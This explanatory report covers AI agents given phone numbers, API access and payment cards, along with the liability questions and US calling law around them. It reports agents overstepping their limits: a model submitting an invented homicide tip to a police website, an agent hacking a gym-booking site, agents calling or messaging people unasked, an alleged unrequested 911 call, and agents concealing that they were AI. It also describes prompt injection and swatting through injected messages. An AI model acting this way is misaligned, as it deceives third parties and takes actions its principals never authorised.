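# AI agents with phone numbers, API access and money: what goes wrong and who is responsible

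## What does an agent receive when it is given a phone number, an API key or a budget?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that runs the model in a loop and carries out actions for it. The model only takes in and produces text, so it needs the software to make phone calls, open accounts or spend money. Since late 2025, hobbyists have joined companies in connecting such software to phone lines, online accounts and payment cards. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. When it calls the wrong person or buys the wrong thing, a human or a company bears the loss. Lawyers also use "agent" for anyone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, but calling software an agent does not make it one in that legal sense.

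Many of the public cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) describes it as an agent that people install and run on their own machines. It was called Clawdbot until late January 2026, then Moltbot for three days, and press reports from that winter use all three names. The project has been linked to the phone network from the start. The first entry in its version history, which Willison (2026) used to trace the names, describes a WhatsApp relay for Twilio, a company that sells phone service to software developers.

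### From model to agent

The software sends the model a text containing the user's instruction, some context and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. The model replies with either ordinary prose or a tool call, a structured request such as "dial this number and say this". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

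The model starts each reply without any memory of the one before. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) calls such replies stateless. An agent's "memory" is a set of records that the software stores and feeds back to the model, which is why the agent can pursue on Thursday something its owner mentioned on Monday.

Most tools also need a credential, meaning a password, key, token or card number that lets its holder act on an account. The software can hold the credential and attach it when it executes the call, so the model need not see it. In OpenClaw, the calling company's token is stored in the settings of the machine that runs the agent. This separation protects less than it seems to if the agent also has full access to the machine. In *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, the blogger thezvi shares Rahul Sood's list of what a Clawdbot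 owner gives the agent: full control of the computer, a browser with the owner's logged-in sessions, email, calendar, lasting memory and the ability to message the owner first. A timer also wakes the agent for scheduled tasks, by default every 30 minutes, so it can act hours after anyone last asked it for anything.

### One instruction, step by step

The table follows an invented user instruction, "find a plumber, phone to book him, pay the deposit", through the loop. The names of the phone actions come from *Voice call plugin*, OpenClaw's documentation for its calling add-on.

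| Step | Tool call | Credential | Who carries it out | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a plumber | Web search | Key for a search service | Search company | The user, if the agent has to show a shortlist first |
| Dial | `voice_call` with the action `initiate_call`, a number and an opening message | Calling company's account token and a rented number | Calling company, then the plumber's phone company | The user, if the software asks before dialling; the calling company, by refusing the number |
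| Agree a time and a price | `continue_call` with the next words to speak | The same token | Calling company and the supplier of the voice | The plumber, by asking for the customer in person |
| Pay the deposit | Browser action on the plumber's payment page | Card number | Plumber's payment company and the card issuer | The user, if payments need approval; the issuer, by declining |
| Note the appointment | New calendar entry | Calendar login | Calendar company | The user, who can also delete it later |

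The loop has no built-in pause, so the user can usually intervene only if someone has set up the software to stop and ask. According to thezvi, Clawdbot did not ask by default. Burgess points out that the software can reject whatever the model proposes, and that each outside service can reject what the software requests. In practice, both checks are much weaker than the design allows. The software may pass every tool call straight through, and a calling company that receives a valid token and a well-formed number has little reason to refuse the request.

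The plumber is the only person certain to be on the call, and he knows the least. He hears a name, a time and an offer to pay, but he cannot see the instruction the agent was given. How far he may rely on what he heard depends on the agent's apparent authority, which is the authority an outsider reasonably infers from what the principal said or did.

### A phone line

An agent's phone number is a line rented through an account with a calling company. According to a Twilio tutorial for developers, an outgoing AI call requires a Twilio account, a purchased number that can carry voice, and an OpenAI account with a key for its live speech service. OpenClaw's add-on works with Twilio and two competitors, Telnyx and Plivo. It needs credentials from the calling company, a number, and a public web address where the company can send updates about the call.

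Two programs may run a phone call together. *Build an AI Voice Assistant with Twilio Voice and Media Streams* (Kamp, 2026) describes a speech model that listens, talks and handles interruptions while a separate reasoning model thinks and calls tools. OpenClaw has a similar live mode, in which the speech model can consult the main agent during a call. A setting determines what the main agent may do when consulted. The narrow option limits it to reading, searching and looking things up in memory, while the broad option lets it use any tool the owner normally allows. Under the broad option, a stranger's words on the phone can reach an agent that also has access to the owner's email and files.

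OpenClaw blocks incoming calls by default. An owner can list numbers that are allowed to call, though the documentation warns that caller ID does not prove who owns a number. For outgoing calls, the number is just a parameter in the tool call. Developers can add their own check. *How to Make Outgoing Calls with Twilio Voice, the OpenAI Realtime API* (Kamp, 2024) includes a function that tests whether the software may call a number before it dials. A calling service can also build in a limit. McDonnell's *ClawdTalk* advertises a line on which the agent can call and text only its owner. Telnyx (2026), which provides the line, says that it connects an existing agent to the phone network without changing the agent's logic, memory or tools. The restriction therefore covers only that line, not anything else the agent has access to.

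A second phone call can't fully undo the first. It can cancel a plumber's visit, but by then he may have turned away another customer. If the first call was a false report to an official, people have already acted on it. The person who answers is normally the first to notice that something is wrong. The agent's owner finds out later, from the stored transcript or when somebody calls back to complain.

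### Keys and logged-in accounts

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another company's service, and an API key is the string of characters that identifies the paying account. A key has a scope, the set of actions it permits. A careful company might issue a key that can read a calendar but not delete anything in it. A logged-in browser session usually has no such limit. The agent is logged in as the customer and can do whatever the customer could do on the site.

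Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first had OpenClaw send him a news digest each morning, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Sood noticed a related problem with WhatsApp, which offered no separate account for a bot. The agent uses the owner's number, so people who receive its messages see the owner's name. Every message that arrives becomes input for the agent, so anyone who writes to that number can attempt prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent then treats as an instruction.

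The account determines how far anyone can undo an agent's actions. The owner can delete a draft, cancel a booking if the merchant still allows it, and restore a file if a backup exists. Sent messages and shared confidential data stay with whoever received them. Recipients notice unwanted messages at once, but a deleted file or changed setting can go unnoticed until the owner looks for it.

Owners easily forget that an API key also lets an agent spend money. Model companies bill by the token, a small unit of text, and phone service providers charge for calls. thezvi quotes a user who joked about spending $100 a day on tokens to cut weekly emails from two to zero.

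### Money

An owner can give an agent money in several forms, and the worst possible loss differs a great deal between them.

An agent with a stored card can spend up to the card's credit limit, and the shop sees only a correct card number. The cardholder can dispute the payment, and if the dispute succeeds, the issuer reverses it through a chargeback, usually at the merchant's expense. A virtual card is a separate number that the issuer generates with its own spending limit, sometimes for use at only one shop. Disputes work in much the same way, but an agent with an $80 limit cannot spend $800, even if it misreads the checkout page. Payment companies can enforce spending caps and signed records of what the user allowed (mandates), among other limits, without relying on the model.

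An agent with a bank login can do everything the account holder can do online, which often includes sending money to strangers. Whether the bank can recover a transfer that has arrived depends largely on how fast it acts and whether the money is still in the receiving account. With a crypto wallet, anyone who holds the private key can sign a transfer, and no institution can reverse it after the network has confirmed it. The money comes back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

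Cardholders usually discover an agent's mistake through a phone alert or their monthly statement, unless a merchant first queries an odd order. The issuer's fraud checks are a weaker safeguard than usual, because an agent using the owner's computer and card can look very much like the owner. With a wallet, the person who checks the balance may be the only one watching.

### The chain of parties

Even the plumber's deposit involves half a dozen parties. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish the companies that supply models from those that supply agents, and both from the principal who delegates a task. The developer trains the model. The agent provider builds it into software with tools. The deployer puts the agent into use and grants it access, and the user gives it instructions. Calling services, payment companies and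 websites then carry out the agent's requests. The third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who never chose to use the agent, such as the plumber.

One party may hold several of these roles. A company that trains a model and sells an agent built around it is both developer and agent provider. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home is both deployer and user, while the agent provider is a project that gives its software away and may never have dealt with that person.

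Burgess traces responsibility along such a chain using what he calls the Downstream Principle, which holds that whoever receives something is free to refuse it, so accepting it is the receiver's own choice. On this view, the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. Gabison and Xian set out an opposing argument that users may be badly placed to recognise a defect in an agent and may be unable to repair one they do recognise. Both arguments are plausible for OpenClaw, whose owners choose every permission but mostly did not write any of the code. Burgess's principle is a theory of causes, and courts have no duty to follow it.

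### Permitted, instructed, intended

When an agent acts, what its credential permits can differ from what the user said, and both can differ from what the user meant. Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay the deposit", meaning an ordinary deposit of about $80, and the stored card has a limit of $5,000. A plumber asks for $600 and the agent pays it. The card permitted the payment and the instruction arguably covered it, but the user never intended it. If the agent had then ordered a new boiler, the card would still have permitted the purchase, but no reading of the instruction would have covered it. Ordering the boiler would be overreach, which is an action that the agent's access makes possible but the user's instructions either forbid or do not cover.

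Better instructions narrow the gap but don't close it. Gabison and Xian note that task descriptions stay incomplete because it is impractical to write down every situation that might arise. They add that models can behave differently when a user repeats an instruction or rewords it without changing its meaning. A human assistant would probably have called back about the $600. An agent might not, and the owner can't tell from last week's good result whether it will. An agent can also go too far in pursuing its owner's goal. Willison describes an OpenClaw agent that hacked an Australian gym-booking website and told its owner that he had moved from fourth place to third.

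The same distinctions apply to the best-known early story about an agent with a telephone. In January 2026 Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company named Creator Buddy, wrote that he had received a call one morning from an unknown number and that the caller was his Clawdbot, "Henry". By his account, the agent had got a number from Twilio overnight, connected it to ChatGPT's voice service and waited for him to wake up. NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* reported the post together with a video in which the agent talks to Finn by phone and opens YouTube on his computer at his request. The video supports the claim that the agent could hold a call and operate the computer, but there is only Finn's word that it set up the line unasked. One reply to his post attributed the whole episode to "automation + permissions + persistence".

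Finn's post calls for some caution because misleading stories about agents were circulating that week. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quoted the post while covering Moltbook, a social network for these agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had checked three widely shared Moltbook screenshots. Two led back to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. None of the three directly concerned Finn.

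Still, the feat was possible. A copy of OpenClaw's *Voice Call (plugin)* (2026) dated 13 January already describes outgoing calls through Twilio, so an agent would have needed credentials more than ingenuity. Other owners also describe agents that set up their own phone service, though with more prompting. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a writer asked his agent to call him and told it to handle the setup. *Claude's First Phone Call* (ejfox, 2026) is a log of 18 January narrated by Claude, Anthropic's model. According to the log, the user had asked only whether Claude could be set up to make calls, and it found a service, connected it and called him without warning for 17 seconds.

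Finn's case would go a step further if he made no request at all. Neither NDTV nor 9to5Mac reports whose Twilio account the agent used or who paid for the number. If Finn had left an account logged in and a card on file, the agent had the credentials to make the call but no instruction to do so. If he had asked about a voice link some days earlier and forgotten, the agent was carrying out an old instruction when he no longer expected it. Twilio's account records and the agent's log would show which happened.

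## What happens when an agent tries to reach the police or emergency services?

Alex Finn says his agent phoned only him. A call to 911 or a tip to detectives is more serious, because public employees have to deal with it and can seldom tell at first whether a person or a program sent it. Few cases are known so far. Anthropic and the Philadelphia police both confirm one, in which a model submitted an invented witness statement to a police website. Two others are each known only from one user's account. The rest come from experiments. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes models that tried to contact the police during Anthropic's alignment research. At the time of writing, O'Reilly did not believe that anyone had seen this outside research. According to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*, an agent running a vending machine in Anthropic's offices drafted an email to the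 FBI over a $2 fee, but the team overseeing it blocked the message.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a tip through the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website that collects information about unsolved killings. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the tip, which described "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in PhillyVoice that the page described no suspect. The model left the name and contact boxes blank but asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant.

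The model sent the tip without being asked to, during an automated Anthropic test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. On a page with a tip form, sending a tip was an obvious example task, and the model did it on the live site. The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered a false witness statement, and a human temp would probably have read it that way.

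Lior reports Anthropic's view that the model wrote the tip as sample content for an exercise, not to mislead the police. A detective reading the tip could not have told the difference, but it could matter in a criminal case, because the Pennsylvania offence described in CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) applies only to a person who knowingly gives a false report.

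No detective read the tip. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which vets such material. Officials have not explained why, so nobody outside the department can say whether a similar tip would also be marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other cases it covers had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes the outcome, but no Anthropic safeguard stopped this tip, and a version with a plausible name and phone number might have got through.

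Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company began reviewing its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The review focused at first on cybersecurity tests and only later included tests on live websites, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

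Accounts differ on when the police learned of the false tip. The department says 7 October, as does the Associated Press story *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times. Lior and ITmedia say 8 October, and ITmedia adds that Anthropic completed technical checks first. The two dates may refer to different contacts, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that company representatives and police officials met the day after the first notice. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

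The police had the tip in their records all along but did not know that an AI agent had sent it, because nothing in an anonymous form identifies the writer as a program. Only Anthropic's logs could link the tip to the agent. Someone who runs an agent at home may never read its logs, so a false tip could stay in a police file permanently.

Anthropic told the police that it had stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. On the day Anthropic published its findings, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports the requirement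 but doesn't name a law behind it.

### Two accounts from users

The older account concerns Gemini, Google's assistant, on an Android phone. In *Notice*, Reddit user caveman1100011 (2025) wrote that a text chat in the early hours of 12 October 2025 had turned into role-play about a dispute and a stolen truck. Gemini repeatedly advised calling 911, and the user declined with "no I'm OK". While Gemini was still preparing its next reply, the phone began to dial 911. The user cancelled within about two seconds, before the call connected.

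Android normally asks the user to confirm before an app places a call. According to the post, Gemini instead passed the call to the Google app, which has phone permission, and the call then took a faster route meant for emergencies such as a detected car crash. The user had turned on a setting that lets Gemini make calls while the phone is locked. The setting's description, as quoted in the post, mentions using your voice to make calls hands-free, but not calls that the assistant starts by itself. If this account is right, the setting allowed a call that the user had just refused.

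Other websites have copied the post, but the copies add no evidence. A phone's log can show which app started a call, but little about why the model started it. The post also contradicts itself. It describes Gemini queuing one standard type of Android call request, then says that a search of the logs found no request of that type. It dates a draft email to 9:56 p.m. and calls this "about 8 hours" after the 2:04 a.m. call, when the gap is nearly 20. The validation it calls independent came from two chatbots, Claude and Grok. These flaws don't disprove the call, and the user did publish the logs for others to inspect. The post lists at least five similar reports since June 2025, including a call to 112 after a joke about shooting a friend. It is unclear about Google's response, reporting no update from the company but also a software update in August 2025 that didn't fix the problem.

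The second account is from October 2026 and involves two OpenClaw agents on one laptop. NDTV (2026) quotes their owner, an X user who goes by "Grok's Therapist" and describes themselves as an AI researcher and ethicist. The agents knew the owner had been ill for some days. The owner went to bed without telling them, and at about 11 p.m. one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the owner. For the next six hours they searched the laptop for contact details, found the home address, looked for ways to reach emergency services and sent the owner more than 60 messages. Neither had a tool for placing calls, but the owner has since given them one.

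The only evidence for the story is the owner's post and the screenshots in it. The story is plausible in outline, given the timer that activates OpenClaw agents. If it is accurate, the lack of a phone line may be the only reason the agents didn't send police to the home of someone who was asleep. A phone line could also have resolved the situation quickly, because a ringing phone is more likely to wake someone than another text message after the first 60. To wake their owner, the agents needed only a line that could call him or her, like the one ClawdTalk advertises.

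### What a call centre needs from a caller

Local emergency call centres, which Americans in the field call public safety answering points (PSAPs), answer 911, 112 or 999 calls. A former dispatcher explains in Police1 why software that simply dials 911 and reads out a summary would serve these centres badly.

The emergency call centre first needs a location precise enough to send a crew to. A chat service often has no reliable address for its user, only an internet connection that may lead to a hotel, an airport or a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). A call from the user's own phone is more useful because the phone network can supply at least a rough position. A number rented from a calling company has no position of its own, so the centre sees at most an address registered to it.

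The call must also reach the right centre. In the United States, that is the one for the caller's area, and a program running on a distant server has no simple way to find it. If the line drops, the dispatcher has to call back. A chat account with a throwaway email address has no number to call. An OpenClaw agent may have one, but the software blocks incoming calls by default, so the dispatcher might not get through.

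Dispatchers then ask whether the patient is breathing, whether anyone in the house has a weapon and whether the door is locked. The former dispatcher describes listening to breathing, silences and background noise, and starting to steer the call within 15 seconds. An agent has to answer from its messages and files. The two OpenClaw agents had an address and knew of an illness, which is more than most chat services could offer, but they couldn't tell sleep from a coma. A language model may also invent a plausible answer, as Haiku did when it recalled a person matching a description that did not exist. An invented answer about a weapon could change which crew the centre sends and how the crew approaches the house.

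An uninformative call still takes up the centre's time. *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2023) explains that centres treat every 911 call as a possible emergency, including hang-ups and silent open lines. If the call-taker can't confirm that the call was an accident, the police may go and check.

### Whether agents should be able to call

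Some people in danger cannot phone for help because they are unconscious, unable to speak, or in a room with the person they are afraid of. Devices already call for some of them. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* describes a Google smartwatch feature, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, that alerts emergency services when the wearer's pulse stops. The former dispatcher argues for going further with the example of someone who types to a chatbot at two in the morning that they do not want to be here tomorrow. A chatbot that recognises the danger offers kind words and a list of hotlines. A friend who got the same message might well call 911, and it is reasonable to ask why a chatbot should not do the same.

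Part of the answer is that a chatbot has to interpret words rather than measure a pulse, as a watch does. People joke, quote song lyrics and write fiction, and the alleged Gemini call came out of a role-play. A misreading sends strangers, perhaps armed, to somebody's home and occupies a crew that another caller may need.

Agents that can call 911 also give attackers a new way to commit swatting, which means making a false emergency report so that armed police go to a victim's address. An attacker might use prompt injection to trick the victim's agent into reporting that its owner has taken hostages. The police would then receive a sincere-sounding report from the victim's own account.

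O'Reilly warns that once people know an AI system can inform the police, lawmakers will probably eventually require it to. A person in trouble might then stop confiding in the chatbot, and it could no longer steer them towards help.

Emergency call centres have had little time to prepare for automated calls. Brandon Abley, chief technology officer of the National Emergency Number Association, warned in Route Fifty that operators may lack the knowledge or procedures to handle them. The same article cites an estimate that connected devices and AI assistants would generate 33% of emergency calls by 2026. That estimate counts watches and crash sensors as well as chatbots, so it is a poor guide to how many calls language-model agents will make.

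### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Real emergencies are rare among the users of a popular product, so most alarms raised by even an accurate detector are false. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and on a given day 100 of them have an emergency that calls for 911. The assistant detects 90% of these emergencies and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of the other users.

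True calls: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False calls: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of calls that are real: 90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

About one call in 112 would be real. Catching all 100 emergencies would raise that only to about one in 100. Reducing false alarms matters far more, but for half of the calls to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000. Lior points out in PhillyVoice that, for agents in general, an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks occurs 100 times a day at a million tasks a day.

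An obvious remedy is to ask the user before dialling, but the result depends on how the software treats silence. It could call only if the user says yes. Suppose that 60 of the 90 people in detected emergencies can answer and say yes, and that 1% of the false alarms also get a yes, by accident or as a joke. Alternatively, the software could call unless the user says no in time. Suppose then that none of the 90 cancels and that 10% of the false alarms go unanswered because the user is asleep or away from the phone.

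| Design | Real calls | False calls | Share real | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call at once | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 undetected |
| Call only after a yes | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 10 undetected, 30 unable to answer |
| Call unless the user says no | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 10 undetected |

Requiring the user to say yes before the agent calls prevents nearly all false alarms, but it fails people who cannot respond, who were the best reason for letting an agent call at all. Treating silence as a yes gets help to those people, but it also sends crews to people who are only asleep. Under that rule, a crew would have been sent to the OpenClaw owner who missed more than 60 messages. Neither design deals well with a suicidal user who answers no, or with an attacker who picks up the phone and answers for the victim.

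A confirmation step also has to work. The Gemini user says the call went out after they had clearly refused it. ITmedia recounts another case from Anthropic's review, in which Haiku was told to fill in a form without submitting it. The model wrongly predicted that the button would lead to another confirmation page, pressed it, and submitted the form. Software that blocks the call until the user taps a button doesn't rely on the model to predict what comes next.

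The former dispatcher in Police1 proposes arrangements that keep a person in charge. The simplest is a button in the chat that dials 911 from the user's own phone, while the software helps the user confirm an address and prepare for the dispatcher's questions. This avoids almost all the routing problems, but the user has to be able to press the button. Users could also enrol in advance with a verified number, a home address and emergency contacts, which the software would pass on with their permission. This would provide a location and a callback number but wouldn't reduce the false-alarm rate.

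Another option is to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who decides whether to call 911. On the figures above, counsellors instead of the 911 centre would have to deal with about 10,090 alerts to find 90 emergencies, but they can at least talk to the user before anyone sends a patrol car. The last proposal is a separate data channel into the call centre for alerts from AI systems. Each alert would include a source, time, location, confidence score and contact details, and supervisors could then decide which alerts to treat as calls. This would keep the alerts out of the queue of waiting callers but give supervisors more work.

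### Who had to stop Android's accidental calls

Consumer software with no language model has already caused large numbers of unwanted calls to emergency services. In 2023 an Android update let users call emergency services by pressing the power button five times. The phone dialled unless the user cancelled within seconds, which is the third design in the table. Phones in pockets and bags set it off. Minneapolis reported thousands of additional accidental calls a month, and Anoka County, also in Minnesota, reported hundreds a day. In Wisconsin, Waukesha County's dispatchers received more than 300 accidental alerts from devices in a single weekend that year, according to Route Fifty.

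Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, wrote to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, asking the company to fix the problem immediately and to say how and when it would do so. The state's emergency communications office also asked residents to learn how the feature worked and, after an accidental call, to stay on the line and explain. It was sensible to ask the company that had changed the software for the repair, since it could change a setting on millions of phones. The letter did not settle who was legally liable for the wasted hours.

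The precedent fits the Gemini report closely because Google makes the model, the assistant and the operating system, so an attorney general would know to write to Google if an AI feature there dialed 911 unprompted. With the OpenClaw agents, several parties could each prevent another call. The project could block emergency numbers by default, the calling company could refuse to connect them, the model's developer could train it to be more cautious, and the owner could remove the calling tool. Only the owner chose to give the agents a phone after hearing them try to raise the alarm.

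### Artificial voices on emergency lines

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a US law older than any of these products, prohibits using an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call emergency lines (47 U.S.C. 227(b)(1)(A)). The ban covers 911 and the emergency lines of hospitals, poison control centres, fire services and police. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Act exempts calls made for emergency purposes and calls to which the called party has expressly consented in advance, so a call centre could agree to accept calls from a particular service.

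An agent that uses a synthetic voice to report a real collapse falls within the emergency exception. The case of the sleeping OpenClaw owner is harder. Under the statute, the exception depends on the purpose of the call, which favours a caller who was honestly mistaken. But the Commission's rules define emergency purposes as calls made necessary by a situation affecting health and safety, and nothing made that call necessary. Purpose is also an awkward test when software placed the call without the owner's knowledge.

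The rule probably does not apply to the other two cases. Gemini's alleged call went out from the user's phone, so the dispatcher would presumably have heard the user and not a synthetic voice. The Philadelphia tip came through a web form, and the rule covers only telephone calls.

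## What rules apply when an agent phones or writes to people?

The law that bars artificial voices from emergency lines also covers ordinary calls to mobile phones and homes. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, has described one such call by its office agent, Bengt. Bengt had a computer, a phone, a camera and money to spend. The company asked it to get a gym assembled, so Bengt had to hire a person. ProgKids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a retelling on the website of a children's coding school, says that Bengt received eight rejections on the odd-job site Taskrabbit before it found a man named Vadim through Yelp. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched him work through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a very good review.

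Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Andon Labs counted both omissions as mistakes and said it would make sure Bengt disclosed both next time. It also noted that Anthropic's published principles for Claude do not cover how the model should behave as an employer, and called for rules that do. When Andon Labs phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he had already recognised a bot by its voice and had no complaints. But he had been paid unusually well, and his opinion was reported by the company whose agent hired him.

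Luna, an Andon agent that manages a shop, interviewed job applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It did not always disclose that it was an AI. In another case, an agent running a café wrote messages under its employees' names. US telephone law does little to address this kind of concealment because it mainly concerns whether the person agreed to be called.

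### Consent to an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) dates from 1991, when automated calls were usually recordings. It bans calls to mobile phones that use autodiallers or artificial or prerecorded voices, with exceptions for prior consent and emergencies. A similar ban covers home landlines, with more exceptions for calls that don't advertise anything. These rules mostly don't cover business landlines, so the plumber in the earlier example is protected on his mobile but probably not on his shop phone.

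Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that consent can be spoken if the call only passes on information, but must be in writing if the call contains advertising. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, has said since 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. That probably covers Bengt's call to Vadim about a job he had taken, and Luna's calls to applicants. It is less certain that it covers calls to a plumber who prints his mobile number on a van, because he could argue that he invited calls from customers but not from their software.

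The Act does not define an artificial voice. In February 2024, weeks after calls to New Hampshire voters used a cloned voice of President Biden, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count. The decision was unanimous and took effect immediately (FCC, 2024). The rule applies even if a person controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), so an owner who types every word for an agent to speak still needs consent. The ruling neither bans AI nor requires consent for using it to write text, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024), so an owner who reads an AI-written script aloud does not need consent.

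The voice is enough to trigger the ban, even if the agent dials only one number. The Congressional Research Service appears to be mistaken in saying that a call with a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialler. The statute joins the two conditions with "or", and so does the definition of a robocall in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September. This matters for agents because they seldom use an autodialler in the legal sense.

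Only outgoing calls need consent. An agent that answers its owner's phone can use an artificial voice without asking anyone first.

### What the caller has to disclose

Artificial-voice calls must begin with the name of whoever is responsible for them and include a contact number. Telemarketing calls must also include an automated way to opt out. The federal rules do not require the caller to mention AI, so Bengt could have complied by opening with Andon Labs' name and number, without telling Vadim it was an AI. A template from Plainstamp goes further and has the caller say that the voice is artificially generated.

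The FCC proposed to close this gap in August 2024. Its proposal, published in the Federal Register, would require callers using an AI-generated voice to disclose this at the start of every call. When asking for consent, callers would also have to tell people that it may cover AI-generated calls. The proposed definition of an AI-generated call covers the use of language models to produce voice or text for an outgoing call, but the duties for texts would apply only to autodialled ones. The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon should identify AI calls.

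The same proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls. Read literally, the current law requires them to get consent before they call someone.

The disclosure rule apparently remains a proposal. When the Congressional Research Service described the consent and identification rules in May 2026, it mentioned no duty to disclose AI. It listed a pending bill, H.R. 1027, that would require disclosure in robocalls that use AI to imitate a human. Another bill, H.R. 334, would require AI-generated messages to identify the caller and calling systems to release the line within five seconds of detecting that the other person has hung up.

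The FCC draft of September 2026, scheduled for the agency's meeting on the 30th, deals with how people withdraw consent and when banks may send fraud alerts. It belongs to a separate proceeding from the disclosure proposal and does not address it, but it could change what an agent has to do when someone says "don't call me again". Under the present rule, people may withdraw consent by any reasonable means, and the caller must comply within ten business days. An agent therefore has to recognise such a request in ordinary conversation, and its software has to record it, because the model does not retain it for the next call. The draft would let callers name an exclusive method, such as a key press or a website, and disregard requests made in any other way. Telemarketing calls would keep their existing opt-out requirements.

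### How far courts must follow the FCC

Until 2025, many federal trial courts treated the FCC's reading of the TCPA as binding, relying on the Hobbs Act, which sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts and sets a 60-day deadline. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over whether the TCPA covered faxes received through an online service. It held, six to three, that a trial court hearing an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself. The court should give the agency's view appropriate respect but may reject it.

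A company sued over an AI agent's calls can therefore argue that the 2024 ruling was wrong. It might say that Congress had in mind machines that play a message, and that a system that listens and replies is closer to a live caller. The ordinary meaning of "artificial" counts against this argument, because it easily covers a synthetic voice. FCC (2024) also cites *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice originated by AI. But that case was about text messages, so the court did not have to decide how the law treats a talking agent.

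Courts seem more likely to reject other parts of the FCC's reading. The statute requires only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the requirement that consent to telemarketing be in writing. The FCC also treats a text as a call, but since *McLaughlin* trial courts have disagreed about whether the do-not-call provisions cover texts. An agent's owner could follow one court's reading and still lose a case in another court.

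### Who places the call

The ban applies to persons, and software is not one, so a court has to find a person or company responsible for each call. Under a test the FCC set out in 2015, someone initiates a call if, given all the circumstances, they took the steps necessary to physically place it or were so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having initiated it. Another factor is whether a company that offers a calling platform knowingly let clients use it for unlawful calls.

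The FCC applied the test to apps that sent text invitations, and two of its examples are useful comparisons for agents. Glide automatically texted everyone in a user's contact list. The user had no real part in deciding whether to send the messages, who got them or what they said, so the FCC treated Glide as the caller. With TextMe, the user pressed a button to invite friends, chose the contacts and pressed another button to send. The FCC called it a close question but decided the user was the caller, even though TextMe wrote the message.

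| Arrangement | Who chooses the recipient | Likely caller under the 2015 test |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a hosted assistant to phone a particular plumber | The user | The user |
| A business uploads 10,000 numbers to a hosted agent | The business | The business, and perhaps also an agent provider that knows the calls are unlawful |
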